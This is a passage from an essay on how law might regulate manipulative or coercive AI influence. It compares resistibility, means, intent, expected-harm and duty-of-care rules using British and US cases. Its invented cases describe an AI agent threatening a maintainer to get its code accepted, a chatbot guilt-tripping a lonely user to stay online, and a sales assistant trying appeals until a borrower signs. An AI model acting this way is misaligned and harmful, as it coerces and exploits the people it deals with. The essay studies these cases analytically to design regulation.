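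Lists give better notice than percentages because a company can compare its own message with the examples. *Kozminski* in effect gave prosecutors a list of two items, physical coercion and legal coercion. The list was clear but left out psychological pressure, and Congress took twelve years to respond. A closed list would become outdated even faster for AI. Designers would rule out the listed methods, and a system that keeps whatever works will tend to end up using others. The 2008 definition is more flexible because it gives psychological, financial and reputational harm as examples and leaves the rest to a general test.

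The remaining option is to let courts decide case by case, so that their decisions can mark out a boundary over time. Dreiband and colleagues contrast the Toures and the Calimlims with a man named Toviave, who brought young relatives to the United States, disciplined them harshly and made them do housework, but cared intensely about their schooling. An appeals court held that this was not forced labour. The court relied more on the authority of parents and state governments than on what the children could resist, but the three cases together show that isolation and lack of schooling count heavily against a defendant.

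However, this takes years, and the companies in the early cases learn where the line is only after crossing it. Courts also see an unrepresentative sample of users. A jury deciding a claim against the invented app would hear from one of the 5,960 people it harmed and from none of the 994,040 people it didn't harm.

The three methods work better together. A regulator could publish examples, treat a high percentage as a reason to investigate, and leave the verdict to a court that can consider how serious the harm was and what the company knew. A low percentage should not automatically protect a company, because averages can hide differences among users.

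### Which problems are special to resistibility

Defenders of the standard can fairly reply that every rule has borderline cases. Midnight is certainly night, even though nobody can name the minute when dusk ends. The judges in *Kozminski* were worried about vagueness, but even they accepted that juries always face some uncertainty in applying a standard. Careless driving and excessive noise are matters of degree too. Many other harms also add up with repetition, and noise that is tolerable once may be unbearable every night. Hard cases alone are therefore a weak objection to the standard.

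One of the less ordinary difficulties is that nobody can directly measure how hard a user found it to refuse, whereas a driver can check their speed on a speedometer.

A resistibility standard is also unusual because a company's unchanged message can become lawful or unlawful as other people get better or worse at resisting it. What counts as careful driving changes over the years too, but a driver can keep up by driving more carefully. A company may even be able to influence how well people resist, for example by paying for lessons in how to resist its own product.

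Tailoring is probably the hardest problem to deal with. Air pollution regulators can protect a susceptible minority, such as people with asthma, by setting a low enough limit, because everyone breathes the same smoke from a factory. But tailored messages differ for each user, so a limit that protects one susceptible group may do nothing for a user with a different weakness.

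## Rules that do not rest on resistibility

When a company writes a message for one person at one moment, other people's reactions are a poor guide to its effect. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) cites the law professor Lauren Willis, who argues that the usual reasonable-person tests no longer work for such advertising. A company may also produce so many versions of a message that it cannot monitor them all or recover them later.

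Lawmakers could replace the reasonable person with a different hypothetical person, as British lawmakers and their advisers have tried to do. They could also drop the question of resistance and base a rule on a company's methods, its aims, the harm it can expect to cause or the care it takes.

### Three British tests

In May 2021 the UK government published a draft Online Safety Bill that would have given the largest online platforms duties about content that was legal but harmful. The draft defined content as harmful to adults if there was a material risk of "a significant adverse physical or psychological impact on an adult of ordinary sensibilities".

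In *Online Safety Bill*, the internet lawyer Graham Smith (2021) traces this person to privacy law, where judges imagine a reasonable person of ordinary sensibilities whose secrets someone has published. The bill's drafters turned that person into a reader and left out the word "reasonable". Smith gives the example of a post predicting that the world will end tomorrow. A reasonable reader would not believe it, but a credulous reader with ordinary sensibilities would be terrified, so the post could count as harmful. The draft therefore protected credulous people, unlike the firmness test in duress.

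The draft also made exceptions to its benchmark. If content was likely to have a particular effect on people with a certain characteristic, the platform had to assume that the imagined adult had that characteristic. If the platform knew or had inferred something relevant about the person a post was aimed at, it had to consider the risk to that person. Smith worried that anyone could then get a post taken down by telling the platform how badly it affected them. That worry is serious when one citizen is writing about another, but less so when a company's own chatbot is writing to a user, because the company can change the message without silencing anybody.

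BILETA, an association of technology law scholars, called the definition of harm very vague in its *Written evidence* to Parliament. When the government introduced the Bill in March 2022, it had replaced the ordinary adult test with one of significant harm to "an appreciable number of adults". The duties about adults were still in the Bill that July, according to Carnegie UK's *Online Safety Bill and the “harmful but legal” debate*, but ministers withdrew them in November. The Online Safety Act 2023 keeps the "appreciable number" wording for content that harms children.

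When a message harms a susceptible minority, counting the people harmed works better than asking how an ordinary adult would respond. If a plea ruins 4,000 isolated users and leaves everyone else unmoved, an ordinary adult would be unaffected, but 4,000 could well be an appreciable number under the Act. The Act gives no figure, so lawyers can still argue about how many is enough.

The Law Commission's *Modernising Communications Offences* (2021) proposed a different test two months after the draft Bill. It recommended an offence of sending a message likely to cause serious distress to someone likely to see it, if the sender intended that harm and had no reasonable excuse. "Likely" meant a real or substantial risk. The offence did not require actual distress, so a sender could be guilty even if the recipient was resilient.

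Several respondents to the consultation wanted prosecutors to have to prove that a reasonable person would have suffered too. The Commission rejected this. If the reasonable person shares only adulthood and a language with the recipient, jurors have to apply a universal standard, which the Commission thought unworkable. If the reasonable person also shares the recipient's age, gender, disability and background, jurors are in effect deciding whether the message was likely to harm the recipient, and the reasonable person adds nothing. The Commission also thought that a sender who exploits a known susceptibility should not be able to rely on how a reasonable person would have reacted.

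This is a good argument, but the proposed offence did not need a reasonable person test partly because it required intent, which protects people who cause distress by accident. The Commission first proposed covering senders who merely knew of a risk, then narrowed the offence to protect free expression. The final version would not have covered a company that knew its chatbot's plea would harm some users but did not intend the harm.

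The government accepted the Law Commission's recommendations but dropped this offence in November 2022 after critics said it threatened free speech. The Commission's *Reform of the communications offences* reports that the Online Safety Act implemented most of the recommendations. The Act makes it an offence to send threats of death or serious harm, or to send knowingly false messages meant to cause harm. Parliament therefore passed offences that depend largely on what the sender does, but not the one that depended mainly on how the audience was likely to react.

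The law of harassment combines the victim's own view with an objective check. Section 26 of the Equality Act 2010 defines harassment as unwanted conduct related to a characteristic such as race, sex or disability that has the purpose or effect of violating someone's dignity or creating a hostile or degrading environment for them. To decide whether the conduct had that effect, a tribunal must consider the victim's perception, the other circumstances, and whether it is reasonable for the conduct to have that effect.

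In *Richmond Pharmacology v Dhaliwal*, a 2009 appeal under an earlier version of this law, a manager had told a departing employee of Indian origin that they would probably meet again unless her family married her off in India. The appeal tribunal upheld her claim, but explained that a claim would fail if the employee felt degraded but was unreasonably prone to take offence.

Tribunals need to consider reasonableness only when a claim rests on the effect of the conduct. If an employee proves that her manager set out to humiliate her, it does not matter whether she was oversensitive. A rule on AI could work the same way. If a company's records showed that it wrote the plea in case B to hold people who were trying to leave, it would not matter whether the lonely user's reaction was reasonable. Without such records, he could still lose for being too easily swayed. The effects part of the test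 also needs a real victim to report how they perceived the conduct, so a developer could not use it to check a message before release.

### A rule on means

A rule on methods would forbid threats, deception and the exploitation of distress whether or not they work, so a regulator would have to prove only that the system used one of them. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) give a reason for looking at methods in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They distinguish the harm that manipulation does to a person's decision-making from the harm that follows from the decision, and say existing safeguards prioritize the latter. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* likewise defines manipulation by its process.

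A rule on means also needs an account of manipulation, which is harder to recognise than threats or lies. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. They call an influence persuasion if the person knows about it and agrees to it, and coercion if he knows about it but does not agree. On this view the plea in case B may not be manipulation, because the user can see what the chatbot is doing. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, treat covertness as a useful sign of manipulation but accept that a guilt trip can manipulate someone who sees through it. Klenk gives the example of an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies. Buyers may know why the agent did it and still want the house.

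Klenk also objects on moral grounds to defining manipulation as hidden influence. If influence stops being manipulation once someone exposes it, the obvious remedy is to teach users to spot it, though restraining the company would be better. A rule on means that used this definition could shift the burden to victims, just as a resistibility standard does.

A list of forbidden phrases would not solve the problem because, as Klenk points out, a phrase like "you promised to give it to me" may be a guilt trip or a fair reminder. His own account depends on why the influencer chose a method, and he suggests testing this by comparing what a system wrote with what it would have written if it had been trying to show the user reasons. In case B, a chatbot with that aim might have mentioned that it was three in the morning and the user had work, but it would not have said that it was going to suffer.

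This comparison is promising because a developer can make it before release, without waiting for anyone to give in. But Klenk admits that the idea of showing someone reasons needs more detail, and that his account might classify every generative AI system as manipulative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still treats the line between harmful manipulation and legitimate influence as an open question.

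Persuaders can also mix good and bad methods. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who gives a client sound medical evidence for exercising and also shames him about his body. A rule on means would have to forbid the shaming without forbidding the evidence. It would forbid the shaming even if the client became healthier, because people with good aims can still use manipulative means, as *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) observes. The coach could have given the evidence without the shaming, though some people will find the rule too strict.

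### A rule on intent or optimisation

A rule based on intent would require proof that someone meant to manipulate or coerce. This works for a fraudster who uses a chatbot to write scam messages, but not for case C, where the assistant found the successful appeal by trial and error and no person chose it.

One option is to define intent by behaviour. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends an action if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the action will serve an objective. They also discuss a definition by their co-author Henry Ashton, which requires that the system had other options, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it.

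The agent in case A seems to meet all four conditions. It could have argued for its code, it can see whether the maintainer accepts the change, it presumably expects the threat to help, and acceptance would complete its task. The third condition is the hardest to prove, because a regulator usually cannot inspect what a model expects. Carroll and colleagues say that researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent or how much of it is enough. But they are wary of leaving intent out, because the rule would then cover a system that did something manipulative once, by accident, while trying out different actions.

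Some lawyers would avoid the problem by changing what has to be proved. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose that courts presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, and hold its developers and users to a standard of reasonable care. Courts sometimes require proof of a speaker's state of mind so that fear of liability does not deter lawful speech. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), for example, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that a person accused of making threats had some awareness of how others would take them. Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give a program this protection, because it has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear. However, a developer who fears liability could make the program refuse lawful requests.

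In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) object to treating AI as incapable of intention, because the law has never treated intent as simply a description of what goes on in a mind. For example, when a program makes a contract that no human has read, the law finds intent in the decision to deploy the program. They would let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes and attribute it to the humans behind the system, without making the system a legal person. In case A, both approaches could hold the agent's operator responsible. The difference between them matters more for crimes that require purpose, where a negligent operator may not deserve the same punishment as a blackmailer.

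A regulator could also examine what a developer trained a system to achieve. Carroll and colleagues say a system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases the reward the system receives in training. Training records can show this, so the regulator would not have to establish what any person or system was thinking. If the company in case B rewarded its chatbot for longer conversations, the chatbot had an incentive to stop people leaving. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, argues that a system optimised for engagement is optimised for the outcomes through which manipulation works. Manipulation would then look like good performance on the company's own measures of success.

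An incentive to manipulate does not prove manipulation, because a system may never learn to act on it. A model may also manipulate without an incentive, by imitating manipulative people in the novels and internet posts it was trained on. A ban on rewarding influence would cover even a maths program that orders exercises to change what pupils believe about algebra. It would make more sense to require companies that reward a system for engagement or sales to show how they prevented manipulation.

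### A rule on expected harm

Under this rule, a regulator would estimate how likely a message is to harm each kind of user and how badly, then add up the expected harm across everyone who receives it. The regulator would not need to imagine a typical user, and could count harm from tailored messages even if no two people received the same one.

The result depends on whether benefits count. Suppose a plea costs 1,000 people £20,000 each, or £20 million in total, and the other 9,999,000 users each get £3 worth of enjoyment from the extra conversation. The benefits come to almost £30 million, so a rule that subtracts harms from benefits would allow the plea. But if benefits do not count, the rule could bar good advice. An assistant that persuades a million people to take up running will probably cause some heart attacks, even if it prevents many more. El-Sayed and colleagues give a smaller example,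 in which someone has good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal but does not know the child is allergic to an ingredient.

A better version would compare the message with the least harmful alternative that offers the same benefit. Users could enjoy the app just as much if it said a plain goodbye when they wanted to leave, but there may be no way to recommend running without some people having heart attacks.

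The regulator would also have to decide what counts as harm. Carroll and colleagues warn against treating every change in a person as harm, because people change anyway and many changes are good. Researchers have tried to estimate how people would have changed without the system, but this requires choosing a baseline, and people's views might have become more extreme in that baseline too. Another option is to ask users how much time they would like to spend on an app next month and compare their answers with the time they actually spend. This would help the user in case B, who wanted to go to bed. It would do less for someone whose wishes the chatbot had already changed, and a company that profits from longer use has a reason to ask the question badly.

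### A duty of care that rises with vulnerability

In *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, Rane (2024) proposes judging an AI system's behaviour by what a reasonable person would have done in its place. This applies the reasonable person test to the source of the influence rather than to the person influenced. One of Rane's examples is *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), in which a man built a haystack at the edge of his land. His neighbour warned him repeatedly that it might catch fire, and he said he would chance it. When it did catch fire, the court judged him by the caution of a prudent person, not by his own best judgement. His liability did not depend on how well the neighbour's cottages could resist fire.

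A duty of this kind can become stricter as a user shows more signs of vulnerability. A company might meet this duty to most users by testing its chatbot before release. But if a user tells the chatbot that he has no friends and has not slept, a careful company would stop the chatbot from pleading with him to stay. An injured user would have to prove that the signs were there, that a reasonable company would have responded to them, and that this company's failure to respond caused his loss, but not that an ordinary user would have stayed online.

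In an ordinary negligence claim, however, people can recover damages only if they have suffered a loss. If the threat does not harm the maintainer in case A, he has no claim, so a regulator would need separate power to enforce the duty. The duty also gives less protection to people who show no sign of trouble. And a company that has to look for vulnerable users will learn who they are and could use that information to exploit them. A legislature could forbid the company to use it for anything except protecting those users.

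Franklin and colleagues would have the law go beyond the usual signs of vulnerability and protect people from exploitation of their whole psychological profile, including their suggestibility, which English judges refused to consider in *Bowen*. The European Parliament's 2023 version of the AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerable people covered "known or predicted personality traits", but the final version leaves them out.

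### How the rules treat the four cases

The table applies each rule to the invented cases.

| Case | Resistibility standard | Means | Intent or optimisation | Expected harm | Rising duty of care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: an agent threatens a volunteer, who refuses | Depends on whether a firm person would have given in | Unlawful | Unlawful if the agent's planning counts as intent | Depends on what such threats do to people in general | Unlawful if the operator neglected reasonable precautions |
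| B: a chatbot's plea keeps a lonely user online | Lawful if ordinary users would log off | Unlawful if the plea exploits distress or deceives him | Unlawful if the company set out to keep people from leaving | Depends on whether other users' enjoyment counts | Unlawful once the chatbot has signs of his isolation |
| C: a sales assistant tries appeals until one works | Each appeal may be lawful, though the series may not be | Lawful if every appeal is honest and exploits no distress | Unlawful if the company rewarded sales regardless of harm | Unlawful if losses to borrowers outweigh the benefits | Unlawful if her data showed that she could not repay |
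| D: an assistant gives a smoker good reasons to quit | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful, unless all intended influence counts | Lawful | Lawful, though he may need a health warning |

Only the rule on means gives a definite answer in case A. The resistibility standard and the rule on expected harm both require an estimate of how people react to such threats, and the duty of care depends on what the operator did beforehand. A regulator who wants to stop a threat before anyone gives in to it has good reason to prefer the rule on means.

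The rules disagree most about Case B. The resistibility standard may clear the company because other people are better able to resist than the man it harmed, and a rule on expected harm may clear it because other people enjoyed themselves. The remaining rules depend on what the company did, aimed at or could have noticed, so other users' resistance or enjoyment does not weaken the man's position.

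The rule on means is weakest in case C. The assistant might tell the borrower only true and relevant things, such as that the interest rate will rise on Friday or that her roof needs repair, without exploiting any distress. The wrong is in the search for whatever will make her sign, not in any single message, and a rule on what the developer optimised for describes that better.

The rules nearly agree about case D, but Carroll and colleagues mention proposals to treat all intentional influence as manipulation, which would condemn the assistant along with the maths program. Under the duty of care, if the smoker has told the assistant that he takes the antipsychotic clozapine, it should advise him to speak to his doctor before he quits, however good its arguments are. Smoking lowers the level of some medicines in the blood, including clozapine, so a patient who stops suddenly may need a smaller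 dose.

### A layered rule

These rules fail in different cases, so a legislature could combine them. Whether an influence is unlawful would depend on the means used. How hard it is to resist would affect the fine or the remedy. A company that knows a user is vulnerable would owe that user more care.

In case A, the threat is unlawful even though the maintainer refused, and the fine depends partly on how much pressure the threat would put on people like him. In case B, the plea is unlawful if it exploits the user's loneliness or makes a false claim about suffering. Most people would log off, which is a reason for a smaller fine, but the company faces a larger one if the user had told the chatbot that he was alone.

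If every appeal in Case C is honest, there are no unlawful means under the rule, and how hard the appeals are to resist never matters. To cover this case, the legislature would have to forbid another practice, such as trying appeals on someone until one works without regard to whether the product will ruin her. The clozapine example requires another change, because the duty to vulnerable users has to apply even when the assistant uses only good arguments.

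Critics of resistibility can fairly reply that the layered rule brings the disputed test back at a later stage. Once a court has found the plea unlawful, the company will argue that it should pay less because the user could easily have logged off. The user will then have to listen to strangers discuss how weak he was, even though he has won the case. If the court accepts the argument and cuts his compensation, he will also bear part of the loss, as he would under the original standard.

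The legislature could prevent much of this by using resistibility only to set fines. A regulator could base the fine on how many departing users the plea held back, without examining any one of them. The injured user would still recover the whole loss that the plea caused. The fine should be at least as large as the profit from the plea. Otherwise a company could choose messages that most people resist and treat the small fines as a business expense.

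This answer works for threats and lies, which are wrong however weak they are, but not for messages like "I'll miss you", which may be friendly to one user and exploitative to another. A regulator has to know how hard it is for the recipient to leave before deciding whether that message is an unlawful means.
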